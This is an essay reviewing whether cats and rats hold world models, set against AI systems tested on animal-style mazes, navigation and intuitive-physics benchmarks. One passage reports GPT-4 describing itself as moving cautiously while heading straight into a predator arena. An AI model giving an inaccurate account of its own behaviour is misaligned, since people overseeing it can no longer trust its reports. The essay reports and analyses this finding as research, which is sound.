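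The individual comparisons are less clear. *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, notes that cats that had heard a rattle looked about equally long whether or not the balls fell out. The result could still hold, because falling balls are interesting in themselves, and that could make up for the lack of surprise. But the evidence then comes mostly from the silent trials, and the cat behaviour consultant Mikel Delgado offered HuffPost a simpler explanation for those. Cats looked least when there was neither a sound nor an object, which may only mean that they were bored. The differences in looking time were also under two seconds. One reader of the blog suggested testing whether gravity matters by having the objects come out sideways.

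In a later experiment, reported in *Socio-spatial cognition in cats* (2021), Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues left each of 50 cats alone in a familiar room and played its owner's voice calling its name five times from a loudspeaker outside. After 2.5 seconds, a sixth call came either from the same speaker or from another inside the room, at least four metres away, which was too far for a person to have moved in that time. The sixth call was in either the owner's voice or a stranger's. Eight people watched the videos, with the calls replaced by plain tones, and rated each cat's surprise from 0 to 4.

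The cats seemed most surprised when their owner's voice appeared to jump across the house. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure with the calls of familiar cats or with non-vocal sounds. They conclude that cats keep track of where an unseen owner is. That is a reasonable reading, but the second speaker was inside the room, and a cat might react strongly to its owner's voice suddenly coming from close by even if it had not kept track of where the owner was. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed a control in which the first five calls came from a stranger and the sixth from the owner.

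If all these results hold up, they would show that cats form expectations about things they can't see, which is part of having a world model. But in each experiment the cat watched or listened while someone else acted. LeCun's *f* predicts the effects of the system's own actions, so testing for it would require the cat to act.

### Pulling strings

String-pulling experiments come closest to testing *f*. In 2009 Whitt and colleagues taught 15 cats to get food by pulling a string, then gave them two strings with food on only one. To choose correctly, a cat has to foresee what pulling each string will do. All the cats could pull a single string, but none reliably chose the right one when two lay side by side. When the strings crossed, one cat consistently chose wrongly and the rest performed at chance.

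Cats are not the only animals that haven't been shown to fully understand strings. According to *Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica) solve multiple-string problems*, researchers have so far suggested such an understanding only for ravens and some primates.

The cats may also have understood more than they showed. An animal's score on any test depends on the ability being tested, whether the animal wants the reward, and whether it can use the equipment. The cats could pull a string, as the single-string trials show, but they may not have cared which string had food on it. Whitt and colleagues suggested that pulling string may have been rewarding in itself. According to Takagi and colleagues (2015), the biologist John Bradshaw has objected that the task has little to do with how cats live.

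Test equipment can also affect how cats behave. In a pilot study, Forman and colleagues put a transparent barrier between three cats and the boxes. The cats walked straight up to it, sat down and made no further attempt. When the researchers made the barrier opaque, it often frightened the cats away. In *Cats Did Not Change Their Problem-Solving Behaviours after Human Demonstrations*, Arahori, Kimura and colleagues (2023) report a series of experiments in which cats watched a person demonstrate how to get food and then did no better themselves. They say the test situation may have contributed to the result.

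But if every success counts as evidence of understanding and every failure is blamed on boredom, no experiment could count against the premise. Failed tests leave open whether cats can predict the effects of pulling a string, though they aren't evidence that cats can.

### Watching a cat jump

Most people who credit cats with planning have watched a cat study a shelf, shift its weight and land exactly on the edge, but have never heard of these experiments. In the comments on Why Evolution Is True, one reader remembers a cat that jumped onto their chest so gently that it must have calculated the jump to arrive with no speed left.

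Another reader replies to this sort of story with a thought experiment in which a robot jumps through a hoop as well as a trained cat by measuring the forces involved and solving the equations of motion. On the Moon, the robot would succeed on its first jump, but the cat would overshoot the hoop because it learned to jump in Earth's gravity. The reader concludes that the cat never understood jumping in the way the robot does.

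This shows less than it seems to, because even a cat with an excellent *f* for its own legs would overshoot, having learned *f* on Earth. So would a human gymnast. A jump on the Moon could distinguish knowledge of physics from experience, but it couldn't distinguish a cat that predicts its jumps from one that jumps from practised habit. A better test would use a new task on Earth, such as a jump the cat has never tried between two familiar places. The experimenter would need to see whether the cat refuses the jumps it can't make before it has failed at any of them. None of the experiments above did this. A cat that looks at a shelf and stays put may have predicted a fall, recognised a distance at which it fell before, or lost interest.

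### Tolman's maps

Experimenters have given rats the equivalent of that new jump many times. Edward Tolman thought a rat in a maze learns the layout, while many psychologists in the first half of the twentieth century thought it learns a chain of responses, each strengthened by the food at the end. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and C. H. Honzik, which Ormrod (2008) describes, one group of rats always found food at the end of the maze, another never did, and a third found none until the eleventh day. Soon after the food appeared, the third group was doing as well as the first. These rats must have been learning their way around earlier, without a reward.

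In Tolman's 1946 experiment, rats learned a roundabout route to food and then found it blocked, with many new paths fanning out from the same starting area. *Of Rats and Men* (Public Radio East, 2013) explains that a rat that had learned only responses should take path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old route. A rat that knew where the food was should instead take a path such as 6, which pointed towards it. The rats chose path 6 most often. Two years later, Tolman wrote that rats and people have "cognitive maps".

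Textbooks tend to stop there. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, criticizes them for leaving out the later experiments, which gave a much more complicated picture. In 1996 Bennett argued that the idea of a cognitive map was no longer useful, and Benhamou argued that scientists should stop assuming mammals have one. The 1946 result also has a weakness, because a rat could choose path 6 by knowing only the direction of the food, without knowing how the passages connect.

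*Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* reports on eight mice trained on four maze layouts in turn. One layout was designed to distinguish animals that head in the general direction of the goal from those that know the structure of the maze. The mice took fewer unnecessary steps in every layout as they gained experience, and they improved most in the one where a sense of direction helps least.

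### Paths that run ahead of the rat

Tolman had to infer rats' mental maps from their behaviour. Since then, neuroscientists have found cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that fire when an animal is in a particular place. By recording enough of these place cells, researchers can use a computer to determine a rat's location from its brain activity alone. They can also detect when the activity corresponds to a place other than where the rat is.

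Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from up to 250 place cells at once in each of four rats. The rats moved around an open, two-metre-square arena with 36 small wells. In each trial, a rat first had to search for chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more from a "home" well, which changed only from day to day. For the first 19 trials of the day, the rat began its trip home from a different well each time, so it had to find a route it hadn't practised that day.

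When a rat paused, its place cells often fired in a sequence that traced a path of up to two metres through the arena in about a tenth of a second. When the rat was away from home, the sequences tended to start at its location and end at the home well. They matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the one it had just taken, including on the first 19 trials. If the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequence usually pointed there.

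This looks a lot like applying *f* several times before moving, but the recordings show only a correlation and don't prove that the sequence guided the choice. Pfeiffer and Foster cite some support from other laboratories, where electrically disrupting the brain events that accompany such sequences impaired rats' working memory. They also say that nobody knew whether the sequences can find a good route around barriers. In an open arena, the best route is close to a straight line.

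The rat may also have no control over these sequences, since similar ones occur during sleep. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, tested whether rats can control their place cells. A rat ran on a large ball to reach goals in a virtual arena while a program learned which brain activity went with which location. The researchers then disconnected the ball. After that, the rat moved through the arena only if its place cells represented a different location, and the program moved it to that location.

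Three of the four rats learned to do this. They took 15.1 seconds on average to reach a goal, compared with 6.9 seconds when they had run, and decoding accounted for a few of the extra seconds. In a second task, the same three rats stayed in the middle of the arena and used their place cells to move a virtual object to a goal and hold it there, sometimes for many seconds without taking a step. To check that the rats weren't just wandering mentally, Lai and colleagues reassigned the goals at random and calculated that the same paths would have taken much longer to reach them.

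So rats can deliberately activate the memory of a place where they aren't. In these tasks they could see a marker at the goal, but in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* other rats learned to activate places that the experimenters had chosen, without a cue. Their brain activity usually represented the target without first representing the places in between. This is remembering a place, which is only part of planning a route. The slow activity that Lai and colleagues trained also differs from the fast sequences that represent places ahead of the rat, and it is still unknown whether rats control those sequences.

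### A labyrinth in ten rewards

Mice can learn a route very fast if the task suits them. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's cage to a dark labyrinth of tunnels and left the animal alone for a night. The entrance led to a junction, each branch led to another junction, and so on through six levels to 64 dead ends. For ten of the 20 mice, which were thirsty, one dead end supplied a drop of water at a time. Counting the way back, every junction offers three options, so a mouse that chose at random would get the whole route right once in

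3⁶ = 729 attempts

All ten thirsty mice found the water, and after about ten drinks on average they could run to it efficiently from the entrance. Late in the night, about three-quarters of their trips to the water had no wrong turns, and the fastest trip took two seconds.

To test whether the mice were following their own scent, the researchers rotated the labyrinth 180 degrees under four experienced mice, moving any scent trail to the opposite side. Three of the four went to the real water first, and the other made one visit to the wrong end before finding it. The rotation still caused some extra visits to the wrong end for an hour or more, so marks in the maze seem to play a small part.

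Some of the learning was sudden. At least five of the ten thirsty mice abruptly began making direct runs to the water from distant parts of the maze much more often. On their first deep trip into the labyrinth, most mice also went directly from a dead end back to the exit, often by a different route from the one they had taken in.

Other behaviour that looked clever had a simpler cause. Mice exploring the labyrinth covered it nearly twice as efficiently as a random walker would. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that a simulated mouse with no memory of where it had been, and only a few habits such as alternating left and right turns, achieved about 87% of a real mouse's efficiency. The mice's direct runs to the water and home are therefore better evidence that they had a mental map than their efficient exploration is.

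How fast a mouse learns depends heavily on the task. In standard laboratory experiments, a mouse licks or moves a paw to choose between two options, and it typically needs weeks of training and thousands of trials to learn one simple decision. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that mice learned about a thousand times faster in the labyrinth. Such a large difference between tasks is a good reason not to read too much into the cats' results with strings.

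Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, have since found similarly fast learning in a three-dimensional labyrinth. Their computer models suggest that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the mouse builds a model of its surroundings, as Tolman would have expected. Mutant mice with no hippocampus and no neocortex, the brain's outer layer, also learned the route, so a mouse can learn a complicated route quickly without the sequences in the hippocampus. These mice explored less efficiently and so took longer, but they remembered the task for weeks.

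### How much of the premise stands

For rats and mice, experiments support much of LeCun's claim. These animals learn the layout of a place without needing a reward, remember it, and find new routes through it, and activity in a rat's brain can trace a path before the rat takes it. But experiments have not shown that a rat compares several imagined routes and picks the best, which is the search LeCun means by planning. Almost all of these experiments also test navigation. They provide little evidence about whether a rat knows that a cup will tip over or that a shelf will bear its weight, so they support LeCun's remark about rats and "the physical world" only if that phrase mostly means space.

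The evidence for cats is much thinner, so LeCun's premise is better supported for rats than for cats, even though the cat comparison made it famous. Cats know that hidden things still exist, and they probably form some expectations from sounds. Vitale Shreve and Udell cite an experiment in which trained cats could still match pictures correctly after ten minutes, which is longer than the hidden-object tests suggest cats can remember. These studies offer almost no direct support for the claim that cats plan complex actions, and cats failed the one task that required them to foresee the result of their own action. It would be surprising if an animal that hunts and climbs as cats do had no internal model of its surroundings, but that is an inference from what mice can do.

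## AI systems given tests made for animals

The most direct way to check the house-cat claim would be to put an animal and a machine through the same experiment, but researchers have rarely done this. More often they rebuild an animal test as a computer game or a page of text, give it to AI systems, and compare the scores with those of children or with figures from older animal experiments. Language models did badly on such tests in 2024 and the best did well in 2026, but the tests had changed as well as the models.

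### Animal-AI

In 2019 more than 60 entrants took part in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition to build a program that could pass animal-style tests it had never seen. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes an updated version of the virtual laboratory used in the competition. A ball-shaped agent moves around a square arena 40 times its own width. Green and yellow balls stand for food and raise its score. Red balls lower the score, which also falls over time. Researchers can copy many classic experiments by adding walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks.

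The 900 tasks come in ten levels. At the first level, the agent only has to fetch food in an open space. At the eighth, it has to remember food that has gone out of sight. At the tenth, it has to use objects as tools. One task imitates the string-pulling test that cats failed. Only one of the blocks in the task has the right shape to drag the food out of a danger zone.

The two best entries used reinforcement learning, in which a program gradually comes to favour actions that earn rewards. Voudouris and his colleagues compared these two programs with 59 children aged six to ten, who had played a sample of 40 tasks. The programs were better than the children at fetching food and about as good at choosing between rewards, but the children did better overall.

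The researchers also tried Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a world model much like LeCun's *f*. Even after 25 million training steps, on material that included one version of each of the 300 test designs, it would have come only 25th out of 64. An agent that followed handwritten rules and learned nothing would have come 27th, although it received the distances to nearby objects directly, while Dreamer-v3 had to work from a small picture. More training might have helped, but a learned world model wasn't enough for the agent to do well on these tests.

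Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, connected three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to the same arena. A model received a picture of what lay ahead, wrote a short script such as "turn 45 degrees, then go forward ten units", and got the next picture only after the script had finished. Each model tried the children's 40 tasks three times. The models passed some tasks in the first two levels and very few after that. At every level, the children did better than the models, and the ten best agents from the competition did at least as well as the models. Adding a worked example to the instructions made no consistent difference.

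The controls explain part of this gap. A model that turned 180 degrees to look behind it never saw food that lay 90 degrees to its right. The arena also allows turns only in steps of six degrees. A child who sets off slightly crooked can correct the mistake at once, but a model that scripts a walk of 20 units with its heading nearly six degrees off will end up to one side of its target by about

20 × tan 6° ≈ 2.1 units

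or twice the agent's width. Mecattaf and colleagues did see models narrowly miss the food in many cases. To save money, they also allowed each model only 30 scripts per task. Each model started every task afresh, whereas a child could learn from one arena to the next. So the scores probably understate how much the models understood about the arena.

A bigger problem for judging AI against cats is that the comparison is with children. A system could score below a six-year-old on all ten levels and be either far ahead of a cat or far behind one.

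### Apple's spatial tests

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it does not yet. The researchers, who work at Apple, built a set of 15 tasks called SPACE. In five of them, a model watches a video of a walk through an unfamiliar environment and then has to show that it knows the layout, for example by pointing from one landmark to another, picking the correct map out of four, or finding a shortcut that the video never showed. The idea of testing for shortcuts goes back to Tolman's experiments with rats. The other ten tasks come mostly from pencil-and-paper tests for people, such as recognising a rotated shape.

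Given first-person pictures, GPT-4o chose the right direction to a landmark 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 83% for people. In the shortcut task, it scored 6.4% on a measure that gives full marks for the shortest path and half marks for a path twice as long. That score rose to about 26% when the researchers replaced the first-person view with a simple overhead map of the surroundings, whether the map was a picture or text.

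On some other tasks, models did much better with text than with pictures. In one, the examiner taps several scattered blocks and the model has to give the order of the taps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 56.5% of the time with pictures and 97.5% with text. Mazes were hard in both forms, even with the whole maze in view. GPT-4o completed about 10% of them from pictures and 22% from text.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the models "fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals". But they had scores only for humans, not animals, and an animal couldn't take most of the tests, such as one that required choosing between four sketched maps. Even in the shortcut task, the models watched a video of somebody else's journey, while a rat learns a maze by running through it. The evidence supports the narrower but still striking conclusion that models already good at mathematics and programming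 could hardly find their way around a simple environment from pictures.

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so there is no reason to assume that current models would score the same.

### Nine rodent tests as text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested more recent models on text versions of nine standard laboratory tests for rats and mice. Five of the tests are mazes. In the Morris water maze, for example, an animal swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden below the surface, and on later trials it has to remember where the platform was. The radial-arm maze has eight arms, four of them with food, and the animal should collect all the food without entering the same arm twice. In the other four tests, the animal presses a lever for food, escapes from an unpleasant stimulus, comes to prefer the chamber where it received a reward, or remembers a symbol and then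 picks the one that doesn't match.

Bugaud drew each apparatus as a grid of typed characters, with # for walls and an arrow for the agent. The three displays were the whole apparatus from above, a smaller area around the agent, and a crude first-person view. A model could go forward, turn left, turn right or stay still, and could choose up to eight actions at a time. It saw its last five observations and the actions it took, and could keep up to 500 characters of notes. Bugaud used the same instructions for every test, telling the model that it was in a behavioural experiment and should collect as much reward as possible, but not how to earn any.

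| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Rats and mice (estimate) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best downloadable model tested | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random actions | 38.0% |

Four models outperformed the rodents. Progress was clearest on the radial-arm maze. The best downloadable model completed it in 10% of trials. GPT-4.1 never did, mostly because it kept choosing to stay where it was. Claude Opus 4.7 completed it every time, compared with Bugaud's estimate of 70% for rodents. These results count against LeCun's 2024 view of memory, at least for memory within a task, because a language model with a small notepad can evidently keep track of where it has been.

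But most of the leading models did badly at a much simpler test, the shuttle box, in which a signal warns the animal that something unpleasant is coming and the animal can avoid it by crossing to the other compartment in time. Most of the proprietary models crossed in time in only 10% to 40% of trials. Rats manage about 70%, an older downloadable model reached 95%, and a simple program that keeps a table of which action brought a reward in which situation reached 100%. Bugaud suggests that the leading models may be too cautious about acting while still unsure what brings a reward. The awkward interface can't be the whole explanation, because the older model used the same one.

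The comparison at the top of the table, 86.7% against 78.9%, is much weaker than it looks because no rat or mouse has taken these tests in this form. Bugaud used published learning curves to estimate how often a trained animal would have met a pass-or-fail standard, but many of those curves record something other than success, such as the length of a swim or the number of errors. Bugaud calls the results "order-of-magnitude reference points". The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, and rats that hadn't exercised reached only about 53%.

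There were also very few trials. Nearly all of the proprietary models had ten tries at each test in each display, and only the most successful display counted towards the average, so an overall score depends on 90 trials. The rodents' average is equivalent to passing 71 of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 73, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 78.

Counting only the best display also inflates the scores. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing some test in any of the three displays. If it takes the test ten times in each, the highest of its three scores will average about 82% because of luck. According to Bugaud, counting only the view from above lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between roughly 72% and 82%, a range that includes the rodents' score.

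The view of the grid from above also shows things the animal could not see. The water maze's "hidden" platform appears as a symbol, and a simple route-finding program that looks for the symbol succeeds every time. Unlike a rat, a model doesn't have to remember where the platform was and only has to work out which symbol to walk to. The goal of the star maze, another of the five tests, is also visible.

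The rodent figures describe animals at the end of their training, which took about 30 sessions for one test. The models started without practice and their early mistakes counted, which put them at a disadvantage. But their training data almost certainly included accounts of these experiments, and they were told in the instructions that they were in one. They may therefore have been able to guess what a lever was for, which a rat has to learn by pressing it.

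Small changes to the set-up also had large effects. The same downloadable model scored from 20% to 57%, depending on how many past moves it was shown, how many actions it chose at once and how Bugaud worded the instructions. Telling it to reason step by step lowered its score. Bugaud therefore treats each score as a result for the model and its interface together, which is sensible but makes a ranking of models against rats even harder to interpret.

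### Clever Hans and the distracted dogs

Psychologists who study animals have been dealing with problems like these for more than a century. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, an article on what AI researchers could learn from them, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn against two opposite mistakes. Under-attribution is denying a subject an ability it has, and over-attribution is crediting it with one it lacks.

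Early researchers made the first mistake with dogs. Like cats, dogs often fail the invisible displacement test, where the food moves inside a container, and the researchers concluded that dogs lack object permanence. Later work found that the container distracts the dogs, and they track it instead of the food. Several other kinds of test now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

Language models have had a similar problem with arithmetic. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, so a sum like 100100100 + 999999 is split into pieces of uneven size. Models do much better when researchers split the numbers more sensibly. Text mazes can cause the same problem, because several wall symbols in a row can merge into one token. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoided this by choosing characters that every model they tested would read as separate tokens. The scripts that Mecattaf and colleagues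 used in the Animal-AI arena probably caused a similar problem, since a model could locate the food exactly and still walk past it.

Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, is a famous case of over-attribution. He had learned to respond to small movements that his owner made unknowingly and that gave away the answers. As an AI counterpart, Voudouris and colleagues point to neural networks that recognise objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people do. A change to the photograph too small for a person to notice can make such a network fail, which suggests that it relies on textures and other surface patterns.

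The symbol for the hidden platform in CheeseBench could be a cue of this kind, since it lets a model pass a test of spatial memory without using spatial memory. An easy check would be to remove the symbol, leave everything else alone and see whether the scores fall. Animal researchers routinely run controls like this. For example, experimenters rotated a labyrinth under four mice to rule out the Clever Hans explanation that the animals were following their own scent.

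Neither underestimating nor overestimating an AI system's abilities is always the safer mistake. People will be tempted to take failures at face value if they want to show that AI is below a cat, and successes if they want to show the opposite. The main danger in the 2024 studies was underestimation. Both dangers are present in CheeseBench, sometimes in the same test.

### From a maze to a page of text

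Turning a maze into text can make it easier or harder, depending on what the text reveals. CheeseBench's view from above makes it easier, because a rat in a maze never sees the layout. Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* They adapted the dark labyrinth in which thirsty mice had learned the way to water after about ten drinks, building one version for people and another for AI.

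The people played a first-person video game in which they could see only one and a half squares ahead, roughly as if feeling their way in the dark. In an hour they collected about 16 rewards on average, compared with about 19 for the mice. Both species found their way back to the entrance faster than they had found the reward, even on the first trip. Some of the people, but none of the mice, slowed themselves down by following the wall, a trick the people had learned for solving mazes.

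The AI version of the test had much less detail. At each step, OpenAI's o1-mini, a language model from 2024, read whether there was a wall, a reward or an empty space in front of it, behind it and on either side. With only this information, it collected no rewards, and neither did a small reinforcement-learning network. The researchers then also gave each system its coordinates and the direction it was facing. With these, o1-mini found a few rewards in 600 steps, but fewer than the average mouse or person found in a similar time. The network learned the best route, but needed 100,000 steps.

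The coordinates helped because they replaced information that a mouse gets from its body. A mouse walking in the dark can feel how far it has gone and which way it has turned, and its brain uses this to keep a running estimate of where it is. A list such as "wall, empty, wall, empty" leaves that information out. In principle, o1-mini could have counted its own moves, so the missing information only partly explains its failure. But it also had to reread its whole history at every step, and after 600 steps it reached the limit of what it could read. By then the run had taken about seven hours and cost $15. The radial-arm results suggest that a more recent model might do much better, but that would have to be tested with the same four-sided view.

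A text version of a maze keeps its logic, including which places connect, which choices lead to food, and what has to be remembered. A model that collects all the food in a text version of the radial-arm maze without revisiting an arm has kept track of its visits, which is the ability the maze was designed to measure. But a rat has to do this while also recognising each arm from different angles, judging how far it has run, ignoring smells and controlling four legs. The model's score of 100% and the animal's estimated 70% are therefore not directly comparable, because the model did only part of the animal's task.

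CheeseBench tests the 2024 version of LeCun's house-cat claim much better than the 2026 version. A text maze is a reasonable place to test his earlier claim that language models can't remember or reason as well as a cat. But it leaves out most of the physical world, which he later said no robot understands as well as a rat.

### Mice against trained agents

Some experiments give mice and artificial agents similar scenes and comparable bodies. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) studied eight thirsty mice that had to cross a 2.75-metre-wide arena to reach water. The mice could hide behind obstacles from a robot acting as a predator, which chased any mouse it could see and blew a puff of air at any that came too close. The artificial agent faced a simulated robot in a two-dimensional computer model of the same arena. Like the mice, it could see the predator only when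 nothing blocked its view.

The agent in this comparison, TD-MPC2, is closer than those in the others to the kind of machine LeCun recommends. It uses reinforcement learning to build a compressed model of its surroundings and plans by searching in that model. It reached the water without being captured in about 80% of runs, compared with 86% for the mice.

The agent and the mice took very different approaches. The agent usually headed straight for the water and visited only 21% of the arena, while the mice visited 77%. About 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls, and none of the agent's did. The mice paused near the entrance in roughly 28% of runs, apparently to look around, and the agent never paused. A mouse avoided the robot after one puff of air, but the agent needed several.

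Han and colleagues describe this as a lack of any instinct for self-preservation. A simpler explanation for much of it is that the agent had a different goal from a mouse's. It gained one point for reaching the water and lost one for a puff of air, and it valued later rewards less than earlier ones. With that scoring, a quick dash that works four times out of five may be a good choice. A mouse is descended from animals that survived real predators, and being caught once would have killed them.

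The researchers' next experiment supports this reading. During training, they multiplied the penalty for bad experiences by 200 and also penalised situations where the agent's possible actions had very different expected results. The modified agent paused near the entrance in 32% of runs and took 13.9 steps on average, compared with 14.0 for the mice. It still used the middle of the arena more than the mice did. But the same basic design could produce caution once training made caution worthwhile, so the original agent's recklessness was poor evidence that it lacked an ability.

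A small additional trial used GPT-4 to move the simulated mouse one step at a time. GPT-4 wrote that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal" while heading straight into the arena, much as the original agent had. There were too few runs for a reliable success rate, but the mismatch suggests that a model's description of its own behaviour may be a poor guide to how cautious it is.

Mice and agents can differ in curiosity too. In one experiment in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), mice explored a box that either contained a small rubber ball from the start or received one after ten minutes. They went to the ball sooner when it appeared in a box they already knew. In a simulated version, an early Dreamer agent did the opposite, taking longer to reach an object that appeared later. As with the predator, a change in training narrowed the gap. Most of the difference went away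 when the researchers had the agent replay surprising and unfamiliar experiences more often.

Rats have also beaten AI at a vision task. Popular Science's *Rats beat AI at recognizing obscured objects* describes an experiment in which rats still recognised objects that had been transformed, and even ones that were partly covered. The image-recognition AI struggled with the partly covered objects.

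Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, turned this kind of contest into a public competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes the task. A mouse runs on a floating styrofoam ball with its head held still, surrounded by screens that show a virtual landscape of trees and grass. It has five seconds to reach a grey object that hardly stands out from the background. Mice took about 13 sessions to learn this, and expert mice succeeded in more than 70% of trials. Competitors trained artificial agents on the same landscape, in clear conditions and in fog. The organisers then tested the agents in both conditions and with three other visual disturbances they had kept secret.

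The scoring rewarded consistency, with half of each agent's score depending on its worst result:

score = ½ × (average success rate) + ½ × (lowest success rate in any condition)

When they launched the competition, Schneider and colleagues reported that the three expert mice kept succeeding under difficult conditions, while the sample agents often failed. The entries did far better than the sample agents. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from a team at the University of Science in Ho Chi Minh City. The paper reports an average success rate of 96.8% and a score of 94.0% on the second measure, which the organisers' rules define as the lowest success rate in any condition. The combined score was 95.4%. The winning agent used two layers to process the image, after the team had tried much larger networks, including one with 24 layers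 that scored only 66%.

Pham and colleagues give no mouse scores for the same conditions, so their results don't show whether the agent beat the mice. It probably did, because its 94% is far above the 70% that the organisers required of an expert mouse in clear conditions. But 70% was a minimum, and some mice may have done much better.

The contest was also uneven. According to the Mouse vs. AI training guide, the mice had trained only in normal conditions, so even the fog was new to them, while the agents could practise in it. The agents' movements were also exact, whereas a mouse had to steer by turning a ball with its feet. The mice lost interest after 15 to 25 minutes, when they had drunk enough. The winning network is tiny by current standards, with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers, and all it can do is run to the grey object.

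## Physical understanding and robots

None of the machines in those tests had to lift, climb or balance anything. LeCun now claims that no robot is nearly as good as a rat at understanding the physical world, and tests in a text maze or a virtual meadow can't settle that. "Understanding" could mean judging what will happen to objects, which researchers test with videos, or acting on them successfully, which requires a robot. A system that is good at one can be bad at the other.

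### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. LeCun made much the same point in Paris in July. In The Next Web's paraphrase, he argued that the tasks people find trivial are the hardest for machines.

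Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined the brain circuits for both so thoroughly that they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is much newer, perhaps less than 100,000 years old by his estimate. On this view, people find mathematics hard because they are bad at it, so a machine can match them without being very good.

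Both the observation and the explanation are open to dispute. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two small numbers, and others are hard for both, such as predicting earthquakes. Neither kind makes an interesting example. If people discuss only the remaining tasks, whatever is easy for one will be hard for the other, even if there is no such pattern across all tasks.

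How long ago an ability evolved is also a poor guide to how hard it is to build. Animals recognised objects long before anyone held a conversation, but neural networks became good at object recognition only about ten years before conversation. A simpler explanation for why robots lag behind chatbots is that the internet is full of text, while recordings of what a robot's motors did and what happened next are scarce. Even V-JEPA 2, the video system built on LeCun's JEPA idea, was trained on far less robot video than internet video.

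### Possible and impossible events

Intuitive physics is the everyday sense of how objects behave. Researchers test it in AI in much the same way as in infants, by showing possible and impossible events and checking whether the viewer can tell them apart. Forman and colleagues tried to test it this way in cats.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,416 computer-generated videos of about ten seconds each for *IntPhys 2*. Some show impossible events, which break one of four rules: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and can't pass through one another. In one scene a silver ball rolls down a path, sometimes towards a brick. It should change course if the brick is there and roll straight on if it isn't, and the impossible versions swap these outcomes. Each movement is possible in one video and impossible in another, so a viewer can't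 identify the impossible videos from the ball's movement alone. Something also blocks the view for part of each scene, so the viewer has to remember what was there.

Researchers can simply ask a chatbot that accepts video whether an event was possible. V-JEPA 2 can't answer questions, so they measure how wrong its predictions are:

surprise = distance between the predicted embedding and the actual embedding

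If the system understands the rule, its surprise should be greater for the impossible video.

The newest scores come from the AI Dashboard, a set of public leaderboards that the Center for AI Safety introduced in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) quote two of them in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*. The table also includes *PhiZero* (2026), a system built specifically to model physical change.

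| Viewer | Correct on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|
| People | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 77.4% |
| Gemini-4 Argon (2026) | 74.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | 57.5% |
| PhiZero (2026) | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 55.6% |
| Guessing | 50% |

This result is awkward for LeCun, because systems that grew out of language models scored about 20 points higher than the architecture he recommends, on a test designed by his then colleagues at Meta. The language-model-based systems also had to judge each video alone, which is harder than picking the odd one out of a pair. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues retested three sizes of V-JEPA 2 on pairs, it scored between 51.8% and 53.8%, which guessing could explain.

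The leading models still make mistakes about six times as often as people. Some may also have been trained on the answers, which are public for most of the videos. Bordes and colleagues withheld the answers to another 344 videos for this reason. People got 92.4% of those right, and the best model in 2025 got 56.4%.

No cat or rat has taken this test. In the closest experiment, by Forman and colleagues, cats paid less attention to the surprising event than to the ordinary one. The videos show that AI is worse than people at intuitive physics, but not that it is worse than cats.

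### A flaw in the older test

LeCun has presented intuitive physics as a strength of his approach. In July he said AMI Labs' video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen, according to The Next Web. Some of the most impressive published evidence for such claims came from the original IntPhys test, on which an earlier V-JEPA model scored 98.3%.

In November 2026 Villar-Corrales and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, reported a flaw in that test. Its designers had made impossible clips by joining the start of one possible clip to the end of another. The two clips had slightly different background noise, one or two shades of grey out of 255, so the noise changed at the join. A program that checked only for this change, and did not model objects or movement, picked out the impossible clip in 99.8% of pairs.

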